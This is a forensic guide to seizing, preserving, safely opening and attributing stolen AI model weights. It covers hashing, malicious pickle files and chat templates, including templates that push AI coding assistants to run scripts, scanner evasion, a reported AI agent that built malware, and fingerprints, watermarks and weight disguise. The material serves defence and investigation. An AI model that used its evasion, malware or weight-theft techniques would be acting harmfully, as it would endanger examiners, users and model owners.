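AI servers often have 2 terabytes of main memory, which takes 33 minutes to copy at 1 gigabyte per second. The contents may change during that time, so the copy may combine data from different moments. Recent logs may take only seconds to copy, so it is reasonable to save them first, although they come fifth in the proposed order.

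Standard procedures may be of limited help here. SWGDE warns in its separate guide to copying computers that the practices it describes may not apply to complex running systems or complex disk arrays. An agency that expects to find such a server should arrange in advance to have someone on call who knows the equipment.

### Recording and copying a 2-terabyte checkpoint

Once the volatile evidence is safe, the examiner can turn to the weights. Take a 2-terabyte checkpoint in 400 files of 5 gigabytes each. The examiner computes a hash for every file with SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The 400 file names and hashes fit in a list of about 40 kilobytes. The examiner then sorts the list in a fixed order and hashes it too:

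final hash = SHA-256(name 1, hash 1, name 2, hash 2, … name 400, hash 400)

A change to any file therefore changes the final hash. An officer can write the final hash on a paper form and use it to check the entire checkpoint years later.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends hashing each file separately for all but small models. A computer can then hash many files at once, and an examiner can check one file without reading the rest. For extremely large models, the guide suggests hashing portions of each large file.

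Reading 2 terabytes at 1 gigabyte per second takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Sending the same amount over a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection takes about 27 minutes if the drives at both ends are fast enough. The examiner can hash the files while copying them but must then read the new copy to confirm that it matches, so a verified copy takes a little over an hour.

#### How many copies to keep

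The examiner should aim to keep one sealed original, which nobody opens unless there is a dispute, and one working copy for the examination, both encrypted. If the thief's drive was not encrypted, encrypting it would change the evidence, so the examiner should make an encrypted forensic image to serve as the sealed original, make the working copy from that image, and lock the drive in a safe. This leaves three copies of the weights until a court allows the police to erase the drive. Making and checking the image and the working copy takes about two and a quarter hours.

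The examiner should record a hash of each encrypted image as well as the hashes of the files inside it. A storage officer can then check that an image is intact without needing the key.

No single person should be able to decrypt the weights, so the agency can split the key between two people. It gives the first person a random number as long as the key. It then combines that number with the key, bit by bit, and gives the result to the second person. Either number is useless alone, but together they restore the key. If one person loses their number, the evidence is lost too, so each should leave a sealed backup in a different safe.

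#### The custody log

Every transfer needs an entry in the custody log. SWGDE asks for a description or identifier of the item, the date and time of receipt, and the name and signature of each person who takes possession. NIST, the US standards agency, has an example form in its guide to evidence management. For weights, the entry should also give the final hash and say whether the transfer created a new copy. Carrying the working copy to the laboratory doesn't create one, but loading it onto the examination machine creates a fourth copy that somebody will later have to delete.

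A log's reliability depends on who can edit it. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes four levels of protection. The first is an ordinary log of who accessed the evidence. In the second, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator who controls the whole log could still rebuild it, and the hashes do not show who did it. The third level uses digital signatures to tie each entry to a person. The fourth shares the log among several organisations, but Vela and Pellicer note that many such systems have never got beyond a laboratory prototype.

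Signatures are probably enough for stolen weights if the agency also sends the latest hash to the court and the defence after each transfer. The agency then could not rewrite the log without contradicting the hashes that the court and the defence hold.

#### Storage for a long case

*Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) advises against solid-state drives for long-term storage because they can lose data without occasional power. Its table lists less than a year of highly reliable storage for an unpowered solid-state drive and less than two years for a hard disk. Ding's case has already lasted longer than both periods. Tape is listed at 20 years, and one modern cartridge can hold 2 terabytes several times over. An agency that keeps the sealed original on a solid-state drive should power it up regularly, verify the hashes and log each check.

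Some of the 2026 study's advice for ordinary evidence would be risky with frontier weights. The study accepts cloud archives and notes that laboratories often keep forensic images on systems outside the evidence unit. Weights should stay off any system that staff share across cases, and off its automatic backups.

### Signed lists of files

To identify the seized files by hash, the examiner needs the owner's list of hashes. If the owner produces the list only after the arrest, the defence can suggest that the owner made it from the seized files. A list the owner signed before the theft is much better evidence.

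The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a standard format for such lists, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in 2025. It lists every file with its hash and adds one digital signature for the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). The owner makes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signed list is a separate file, so the owner does not have to alter the model. The checking program first verifies the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the list (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

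A signature does not prove when it was made, since an owner could sign a list today and claim to have done so last year. To address this, the OMS software by default records each signature in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes. A frontier developer may not want public entries about its unreleased models and could use a private log instead, but the defence would have more reason to distrust it. A better option is to send only the final hash to an independent timestamping service, which learns nothing about the model. The developer would also have to sign its internal checkpoints, since a thief may take an unreleased one.

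The Coalition for Secure AI lists intellectual property protection among the benefits of signing, but signing is of limited use against theft. A thief can leave the signature file behind or sign the stolen weights with a different key. The signature shows who signed the files, which is not necessarily who trained the model.

### What a matching hash proves

A SHA-256 hash that matches one on the owner's list establishes that the seized file and the owner's file are the same, because an accidental match is extremely unlikely and nobody knows how to create a different file with a given hash. Older methods such as MD5 are less safe because people can deliberately create two different files with the same hash. SWGDE recommends using more than one method. If the examiner hashes the working copy again later, a match also shows that it has not changed since the first hash.

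A matching hash does not show who put the file on the computer, when they did so or whether they ever ran the model. It also does not show that the copy is stolen, because a contractor or cloud host may hold the same files with the owner's permission. And it does not rule out changes made before the first hash. If an officer opened the model and accidentally altered a settings file before hashing it, every later hash would match the altered version.

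The individual hashes are useful even when the final hash does not match. If the thief copied only 300 of the 400 files, the 300 matches still identify the source. If 399 files match and one does not, the examiner should check whether that file is damaged or was deliberately changed. If none match, as after quantisation, the examiner will have to compare the weights themselves.

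## Model files that run code when opened: malicious uploads to Hugging Face

To compare the weights themselves, the examiner has to open the files, and opening some formats also runs a program included in the files. A thief could use such a program to wipe the examiner's machine or steal the passwords on it. No public case involves a stolen frontier model rigged this way, but people have repeatedly uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, and security researchers have published how they found them.

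### How opening a file can run code

The best-known dangerous format is pickle, which the programming language Python uses to save almost any kind of object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out as it reads the file. An instruction can fetch a function from software on the machine and call it. An ordinary checkpoint calls functions that assemble blocks of numbers, but a malicious one can call a function that passes commands to the operating system. PyTorch, the library most developers use to train models, saves its files with pickle.

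Code can also come in separate Python files, which a developer may supply to describe a model's unusual design. Hugging Face's loading software runs these files if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) warns that this gives a stranger's code full access to the system. An examiner with a frontier model of secret design would be tempted to turn the setting on, because standard software could not load the model otherwise.

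Most chat models also come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Some server software runs templates without restrictions, so a malicious template can run commands on the server. Even a restricted template can add hidden instructions to the model's input, but these have no effect until somebody runs the model.

Finally, the program that reads the file may have a flaw that lets the file run code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) report six previously unknown flaws of this kind in loading methods that developers advertise as secure, including some in the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used AI library. They conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading, because safety also depends on the software that reads the file.

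### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face's safetensors format removes most of the danger. A safetensors file contains a short header, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the blocks themselves. It contains no instructions to run. The standard reader also rejects a file with extra bytes that belong to no block. GGUF, llama.cpp's format, is also data, but it includes the chat template, and programs ignore anything after the last block.

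A safetensors file can still sit in a folder with a malicious template or Python file, and its weights can conceal data. EvilModel (2021) showed that an attacker can hide malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. The malware is harmless until another program extracts it, so it can't harm an examiner who only reads the weights.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. The most popular of these files was downloaded 7.2 million times a month. The share is probably higher among checkpoints stolen from a developer's training system, because engineers save those for their own use and want to keep the optimiser's state and other Python objects.

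PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, on by default since version 2.6, that accepts blocks of numbers and simple values but does not fetch other functions. An examiner should use it, but rely first on an isolated machine.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

On 6 February 2025, ReversingLabs (2025), a security company, announced that it had found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. ReversingLabs' own scanner checked whether model files could run code, start new processes or open network connections, and it flagged both models for all three. Analysts then listed the instructions in the files without running them. Near the beginning, they found code that would connect to a fixed internet address and give whoever was there control of the machine that opened the file.

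The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way, which was probably why the site's scanner, PickleScan, missed them. The pickle data was also broken shortly after the malicious code. ReversingLabs tested the effect with two harmless files that differed by one byte. PickleScan flagged the valid file, but for the broken one it reported an error and gave no warning. Python ran the code in both files because it executes pickle instructions in order, and the code came before the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of ReversingLabs reporting them on 20 January and changed PickleScan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, but it described the files as proofs of concept, which suggests it was not exaggerating the threat.

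The danger may be in a script supplied with the model rather than in the model file. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, among Hugging Face's most popular repositories. The page told users to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) gives a figure of about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, and HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with a similar script. The number of victims was probably far lower, since HiddenLayer considered the download figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The malware also checked whether it was on a virtual machine, which analysts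 often use to study suspicious files, so an examiner who runs a script on one and sees nothing happen should not conclude that the script is safe.

In November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün published *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, which reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. The scan looked for suspicious chat templates and for data after the last block of weights, without running any model. It found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two had Windows spyware at the end of the file. Days after the upload, their publisher changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command that would extract and start the spyware. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, points out that chatting with the model was harmless unless the user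 ran that command. The other three models had templates designed to make AI coding assistants download and run a script.

People who downloaded the first two models before the change have the hidden program but not the template that triggers it, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). An examiner who finds one of these early copies could chat with it at length and notice nothing. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face has since disabled all five models, though a copy of one stayed on Ollama's site.

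An AI agent apparently built another malicious upload that month. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays a report by the security company JFrog on a fake Llama model uploaded on 24 November, which combined custom Python code, pickle files and a malicious template. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malware published the agent's passwords on Hugging Face. JFrog used the leaked data to work out what had built the model. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that contained only code and no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

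Malicious uploads are rare, at least the kinds researchers know how to find. Düzgün's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to Faisal, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. The odds for a seized checkpoint could be very different. Most uploaders of malware want strangers to open their files and have to get past a public scanner. A thief would normally want the stolen model to load without trouble, but one who expected a police search could add malicious code aimed at a single examiner, and that code would never have been scanned before.

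### What scanners miss

Most scanners read the instructions in a pickle file and compare the functions it calls with a list of dangerous ones or a list of safe ones. A list of dangerous functions is never complete, while a list of safe ones causes many false alarms. Two papers from 2026 measured the effect of these weaknesses. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* used 84 malicious and 252 harmless files from an earlier benchmark. For *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues built 145 groups of artificial files, of which 70 were malicious, 65 harmless and 10 deliberately damaged.

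| Scanner | Test | Malicious, missed | Malicious, no verdict | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | *I Don't Care How You Hide It* | 9 of 84 | None listed | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | *I Don't Care How You Hide It* | 5 of 84 | None listed | 16 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 65 |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
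| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 0 of 70 | 10 of 70 | 50 of 65 |

In the first test, one of the files that both scanners missed was mislabeled and contained no malicious code, so the correct numbers are eight and four. In the second, ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it returned none for most of the malicious groups. An examiner who treated a missing verdict as a pass would have opened those files. ModelAudit flagged every malicious group but also nearly every harmless one. The artificial files in that test deliberately used unusual features, so ordinary checkpoints may cause fewer false alarms.

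Hugging Face's own safety labels have also been unreliable. A 2024 study, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, found that the site had flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in unsafe formats, mainly because it checked only pickle. By 2026 the site was also flagging harmless files. Qin and colleagues found 21 popular files labelled unsafe and judged all of them harmless. Their scanner, DITTO, traces what a file's instructions would do without running the dangerous ones. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. They built both the scanner and the benchmark, so an independent test could well give worse results.

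An examiner has only one model to check, so they can check it more thoroughly than Hugging Face can. The pickle part of a language model's checkpoint repeats the same few instructions for each block of numbers, so the list of different functions it calls should be short enough for a person to read. Scanners are useful for a first look, but the examiner should treat an error or a missing verdict as a warning.

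### Canaries in model files

An owner can use the same weakness in pickle to detect theft. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to add a canary, a few lines of code that run when somebody loads the model file. The code looks up an internet address unique to that file, and the service that issued the address alerts the owner. The model otherwise works normally. The owner can leave a decoy model where authorised staff have no reason to go, or put a canary in a real model to track its use. NVIDIA prefers safetensors, which has no place for such code, and suggests canaries for organisations that still need pickle.

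If a seized file contains a canary, the owner's alerts may show when somebody loaded the copy. But the lookup usually goes through an internet provider's server, so the alert may identify the provider rather than the thief's computer. The alert may also have come from one of the owner's employees loading the file by mistake. If there was no alert, the thief may have worked offline or converted the model to another format, which removes the canary.

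An examiner who opens the file on a connected machine also sets off the alert. The owner may mistake the examiner for a second thief, and if the suspect is an employee, the alert may go to the suspect's own team. The alert is more serious if the model came from a criminal group or a hostile laboratory, which would learn that somebody had the copy and roughly where. NVIDIA notes that the code could also collect details about the machine. The examiner should ask a cooperating owner about canaries before opening anything. If the list of instructions contains an unfamiliar address, nobody should look it up, because the lookup itself sends the alert.

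### Converting a seized copy

The safest approach is to copy the numbers from the seized files into a new safetensors file. The examiner does this from a working copy, never the sealed original, on a machine with no network connection and nothing else of value on it. The files should not go through an agency's automated evidence-processing system. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes how the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in a similar automated system.

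The examiner first lists the contents without loading them. Qin and colleagues found that a file's extension does not reliably show whether it uses pickle, so checking file names is not enough. A PyTorch checkpoint is normally a ZIP archive with a small pickle file and the numbers in separate entries. Python has a standard tool that prints pickle instructions without running them. The examiner can open settings, templates and custom code in a plain text viewer. The header of a GGUF file gives the position of the last block, so the examiner can detect any data after it.

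Next, the examiner extracts the numbers with a program that accepts only the instructions needed to describe them, such as PyTorch's restricted mode. These programs sometimes reject harmless files. One called PickleBall rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, although 36 of the 51 were image-recognition models from a single family. If the program rejects a seized checkpoint, a specialist should read the rejected instruction rather than switch to unrestricted loading to save time, because that could run malicious code in the file.

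The program then writes the numbers to a safetensors file at their original precision. Quantising them could erase small differences that help show where the model came from. The examiner hashes the old and new files. Those hashes will differ, so the examiner also hashes each block of numbers before and after:

SHA-256(block in the seized file) = SHA-256(same block in the converted file)

If this holds for every block, the conversion has not changed the weights. Some blocks may need explaining. For example, PyTorch can store one block under two names, but safetensors requires separate data for each name, so the program has to duplicate the block or drop one name.

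*On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) lists principles for sound digital evidence that apply here. Examiners should change as little as possible, document every known error and use methods that give the same result each time. The conversion record should therefore include the software versions, the exact commands, any blocks that needed special treatment and everything left out of the new file. Another examiner could then repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. The converted file also needs its own entry in the custody log.

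Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, can rebuild a GGUF file without hidden data or a malicious template. It was new in November 2026, so an examiner should confirm independently that the weights are unchanged. Cleaning may remove evidence, such as malware the thief added or a canary, so the examiner should save whatever the tool removes.

Conversion makes the file safer to load but keeps the same weights, so the model behaves as it did before. Any backdoor trained into the weights carries over to the new file. The two GGUF models that printed a malicious command did so because of their templates, so a clean template would stop them. If their publisher had trained this behavior into the weights instead, the converted models would still print the command.

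## Proving which model a copy came from: the Solar Open dispute of January 2026

Once the seized files are safe to open, an examiner can compare their weights with the owner's. A dispute in South Korea showed that the choice of measure matters a great deal. It concerned a published model rather than a theft, but the accuser, like an examiner, had to determine whether one set of weights came from another.

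### The accusation and the reply

The South Korean government runs a competition to build domestic AI models that teams must train from scratch, starting from random weights. On 30 December 2025, one team, the start-up Upstage, presented Solar Open 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model. Two days later Ko Suk-hyun, who runs another start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had made it by fine-tuning (further training) GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

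These were normalisation weights. Before each main step of its calculation, a language model rescales the numbers passing through it to a standard size, then multiplies each one by a learned weight. Both models have two sets of 4,096 such weights in every layer. The weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training.

DigitalToday reports that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied the next day in front of about 70 people from industry and government, with about 2,000 more watching online. He showed training logs and checkpoints. KoreaTechDesk describes curves in which the model's error started high and fell gradually, while its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose. A model fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air would have started with a low error.

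A developer whose weights have been stolen should have similar records, while the thief usually has only the final checkpoint. A full series of checkpoints is much harder to fake than logs, which are easy to invent. An examiner can compare each checkpoint with the suspected source, or repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether the result resembles the next. In a court case, an independent examiner should do this.

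Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Kim said that the normalisation weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. The figure is right, since the model's 48 layers each have two sets of 4,096 normalisation weights, or 393,216 altogether. But according to DigitalToday, he concluded from it that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models, which does not follow. KoreaTechDesk wrongly reported the 0.0004% as the share of weights that matched.

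Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar Open's has 196,000 entries and the other model's has about 150,000, with about 80,000 in common. He gave the overlap as 41%, which is the share of Solar Open's entries, but it is 53% of the other model's. Both are below the 70% he considered typical of related tokenizers. But someone who copies a model can replace its tokenizer and retrain the affected weights, so a low overlap doesn't rule out copying.

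DigitalToday reports that Ko apologised on 3 January for publishing the claim "without more rigorously verifying the basis". Upstage passed the government's first evaluation on 15 January (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026) and was still in the competition in August (Money Today, 2026).

Another team, led by Naver Cloud, was eliminated in January because the ministry judged that its model did not meet the independence criteria. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, the reason was the weights of the model's encoder, which converts input such as images into numbers that the rest of the model can use. A developer can train most of a model itself and take one component from elsewhere, so an examiner should test the components separately.

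### Why a similarity of 0.95 meant so little

Ko's measure was cosine similarity. To calculate it for two lists of weights, a and b, one multiplies each pair of corresponding weights, adds up the results (written a · b) and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional. For weights that average zero, it is close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. Normalisation weights do not average zero, and two unrelated lists of positive numbers score highly just because both are positive. If the values in each list vary independently around their average, the expected score is

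cos(a, b) ≈ 1 / √((1 + v_a²) × (1 + v_b²))

where v is a list's standard deviation divided by its average. With v at 0.23 for both lists, the expected cosine is 0.95. Shuffling one of the lists would make almost no difference to this score, even though it destroys any real match between the individual weights.

The Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each list's average first:

r = cos(a − average of a, b − average of b)

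Ko's own company, Sionic AI, published this calculation in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The analysis added two kinds of comparison that the original accusation needed, one between models known to be related and the other between unrelated models. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, while Microsoft developed Phi-3.5-MoE independently of both Solar Open and GLM.

| Pair | Relationship | Highest cosine in any layer | Correlation in that layer |
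|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The disputed pair scored no higher than the independent pairs. Its cosine averaged 0.950 between layers in the same position and 0.940 between layers in different positions, so layer position hardly mattered. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 values typically have a correlation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, either positive or negative. A correlation of 0.02 is therefore close to what chance produces, while the 1.00 for INTELLECT-3 is more than sixty times the typical chance result.

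Some of Sionic AI's figures conflict. It gives GLM-4.5-Air 46 layers in one place and 47 in another. It also lists a standard deviation of 0.0012 for the cosines between layers in the same position, but if one of 47 layers reached 0.99 and the average was 0.950, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.0059. These errors don't make the accusation more credible, because the correlations are near zero throughout, but similar errors in an expert's report would help a defence lawyer discredit it.

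A low correlation between normalisation weights does not rule out copying either. A thief can multiply these weights into the next matrix and set them all to 1, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but removes the evidence. Sionic AI concluded that normalisation weights alone could not show where a model came from. It recommended fingerprints, which are measurable properties of a model that survive some alteration.

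### Comparing the rest of the weights

An examiner has several better methods, and the right choice depends on what the owner can supply and what the thief did to the copy.

| Method | What the owner supplies | Must the model run? | After quantisation | After fine-tuning | After merging with another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash match | List of hashes | No | Fails | Fails for changed files | Fails |
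| Comparison of weight matrices | Reference copy | No | Works, with rounding differences | Usually works | Works if much of the original remains |
| Independence test | Reference copy | Only in some versions | Should work | Worked in published tests | Should detect a large shared part |
| Planted phrases | Prompts and expected answers | Yes | Usually survive | Some may fade | Some may fade |
| Watermark in the weights | Secret key | No | Should survive mild rounding | Survived a short test | Becomes weaker |

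Most of a model's weights are in large matrices (grids of numbers) whose values average close to zero, so cosine similarity works much better on them than on normalisation weights. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16.8 million weights, and two unrelated ones typically score about 0.0002. The examiner can also measure the size of the difference:

difference = |W_seized − W_owner| / |W_owner|

This measure is 0 for identical matrices and about 1.4 for unrelated ones with the same spread of values. Rounding to 8 bits typically gives about 0.01, and rounding to 4 bits about 0.1. Fine-tuning also tends to change weights only slightly. In INTELLECT-3, it altered about 96% of the normalisation weights in the earliest layers and 0.1% in the deepest, but the correlation with GLM-4.5-Air stayed close to 1.

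#### Undoing a disguise

A thief can disguise the matrices without changing how the model behaves. Each layer contains thousands of internal units in an arbitrary order. If W₁ feeds numbers into the units and W₂ takes them out, the thief can reorder the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way. With a reference copy, the examiner can use a computer to find the pairing of units that gives the best match, and then compare the matrices. In many recent models, the thief can also double one set of a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights. The examiner should reverse this rescaling first by bringing each unit to a standard size.

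The attention layers, which determine how strongly each word affects the others, allow a more complicated disguise. Their scores depend on two matrices, W_Q and W_K, but only through the product W_QᵀW_K (the ᵀ means that the rows and columns are swapped). Someone can therefore mix the rows of both matrices with an invertible matrix O:

W_Q′ = (O⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q and W_K′ = O W_K

W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ = W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

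*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considered this trick as a defence. If a company keeps changing O, a thief who takes the weights a little at a time gets pieces that do not fit together. The paper found that an attacker could undo most of the disguise by working from the unchanged product. An examiner can compare the two models' products without undoing the disguise.

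REEF, one of the two fingerprints Sionic AI recommended, compares the models' internal activity instead of their weights. The examiner runs both models on the same texts, records the numbers inside them as tables X and Y (one row per text, with the average of each column subtracted) and calculates

CKA = |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| × |YᵀY|)

where |·| is again the square root of the sum of squares. Reordering or rotating the internal units does not affect the score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the models can have layers of different widths. The other fingerprint, HuRef, uses the finding that fine-tuning hardly changes the overall direction of a model's weights.

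#### Matches between unrelated models and relatives

The examiner should also run every comparison on unrelated models. Unrelated capable models may process the same text in similar ways, which raises their CKA. Searching for the best pairing of units also raises the score of unrelated matrices, because the search picks the best of an enormous number of pairings.

A genuine match does not by itself prove theft, because two companies that fine-tune the same open-weight model will have closely matching weights even if neither copied the other. The examiner should therefore compare the seized copy with public models first. A match also does not show which model came first, so the owner still needs dated training records.

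Merging makes it harder to identify the exact source. People who merge models usually average the weights of several versions of one original:

W_merged = ½ W_A + ½ W_B

The result resembles both versions and their common ancestor. The examiner may be able to identify the family with confidence but not the version the thief took.

### A test that gives a p-value

A court may want to know how often two unrelated models would match this closely by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this. The examiner first assumes that the developers trained the two models from separate random weights. If so, unit 17 in one model has no particular connection to unit 17 in the other, and shuffling one model's units does not lower the similarity on average. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its units in the original order, so shuffling them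 destroys the match.

The examiner scores the real pair, then shuffles the units and scores the pair again many times. If k of n shuffled versions score at least as high as the real pair, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

When none of 999 shuffles scores as high, p is 0.001. If the models were independent, a score this high would occur at most once in a thousand tests. That does not mean there is a one in a thousand chance that the defendant is innocent. If an examiner tests a seized model against 1,000 public models at this threshold, about one will match by chance, so a broad search needs a much stricter threshold.

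Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A thief can defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's units, so the researchers developed another version that matches units by how they respond to input. This requires the examiner to run at least part of each model. The second version also works even if the architecture has changed, and it can show which components came from the other model. Its results are not exact p-values, though they behaved like p-values in the researchers' experiments.

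### Planted phrases

An owner can prepare for theft by training a model to answer certain strange prompts with fixed, unlikely phrases. These phrases serve as a hidden signature, and the technique is similar to the one attackers use to plant backdoors. The planted phrases are part of the weights, so they survive conversion to another format, unlike the canaries that some owners put in model files. The examiner runs the suspected copy offline, enters the prompts and counts the expected answers.

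Suppose the owner planted ten phrases, and an unrelated model would give each expected answer by chance once in a thousand tries. If the answers are independent, the probability of getting all ten is

(1/1000)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

If fine-tuning has erased four of the phrases, the remaining six are still strong evidence. Under the same assumption, the probability that an unrelated model would give at least six of the ten answers is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

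However, the answers may not be independent. If all ten end in the same word, a model that often uses that word could give several of them. The owner might have written the prompts in a common style that leads models towards similar answers, or the phrases could have leaked onto the internet and into other developers' training data. If there is a one in a million chance that some shared cause produces all ten answers, the probability of a false match is about 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻³⁰. The chance that the laboratory mislabelled a file is also far higher than 10⁻³⁰.

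Even the figure of one in a thousand needs evidence. The examiner could try the prompts on many unrelated models. If 3,000 independent attempts produced no expected answers, the examiner could reasonably conclude, with 95% confidence, that the chance of an unrelated model giving one is below about one in a thousand. Tests on a handful of models with the same ancestor would be much weaker evidence.

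Like the list of file hashes, the list of phrases needs an independent timestamp from before the theft, because anyone with a model can find ten odd prompts, write down its answers and claim to have planted them. The owner should add random text to the list before hashing it, so nobody can guess its contents from the hash. The owner should also hold back some phrases for a second test, because anyone who sees the first set can train the model to forget them.

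Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten published fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. They assumed that the thief was running the model as a service and could control its inputs and outputs. An examiner with the seized weights can run the model without the thief's filters. But retraining can remove planted phrases from the weights themselves, so their absence does not show that the model is unrelated to the original.

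Planted phrases can also help distinguish theft from distillation. A competitor that trains on a model's ordinary answers is unlikely to send that model the secret prompts, so the competitor's own model should not learn the phrases. If it produces most of them when given those prompts, somebody probably copied the weights.

### Watermarks and the Mistral leak

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, and described it as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. RAND counted this Mistral case as a possible leak. Mensch did not say how the watermark worked or whether it had helped identify the customer. Comparing the weights would probably have shown a relationship with Llama 2 as well, so a watermark had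 an obvious use.

A watermark in the weights can record when and where a company made a copy, as well as the owner's name. Brown and colleagues tested a scheme that stores the time and place in a 128-bit message. A company could put a different message in the copy for each server or customer, then read the message in a stolen copy to find out where the leak began.

To write the message, the software secretly selects R weights in one layer and creates a random pattern of pluses and minuses across them for each bit. It adds the pattern faintly to the weights for a 1 and subtracts it for a 0. To read bit k, the examiner calculates

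r_k = (1 / γR) × Σ_j W_j S_kj

where W_j is a selected weight, S_kj is the plus or minus in the secret pattern, and γ sets the strength of the watermark. A positive result means 1 and a negative result means 0. The weights' original values mostly cancel out because they have nothing to do with the pattern. The examiner needs the secret key (the selected positions and patterns) but not the reference copy, unless the thief has reordered the weights. The owner should timestamp the key as well, because someone who chooses the pattern afterwards can make almost any model appear to contain a message.

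Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 processor. Brown and colleagues also adjusted the watermark so that ordinary fine-tuning was less likely to disturb it. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The code can reliably correct only about seven wrong bits out of 511, or 1.4%, so the error rate must have been well below 3%. They tested only one layer and did not try to remove the watermark.

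### Weights compressed for theft

Brown and colleagues' paper is mainly about a thief who compresses a model into a much smaller file before sending it out. Ordinary quantisation has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept more damage. The compression software replaces groups of weights with entries from a small table of typical values, then repeats the process on the remaining errors. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains them further to repair the damage.

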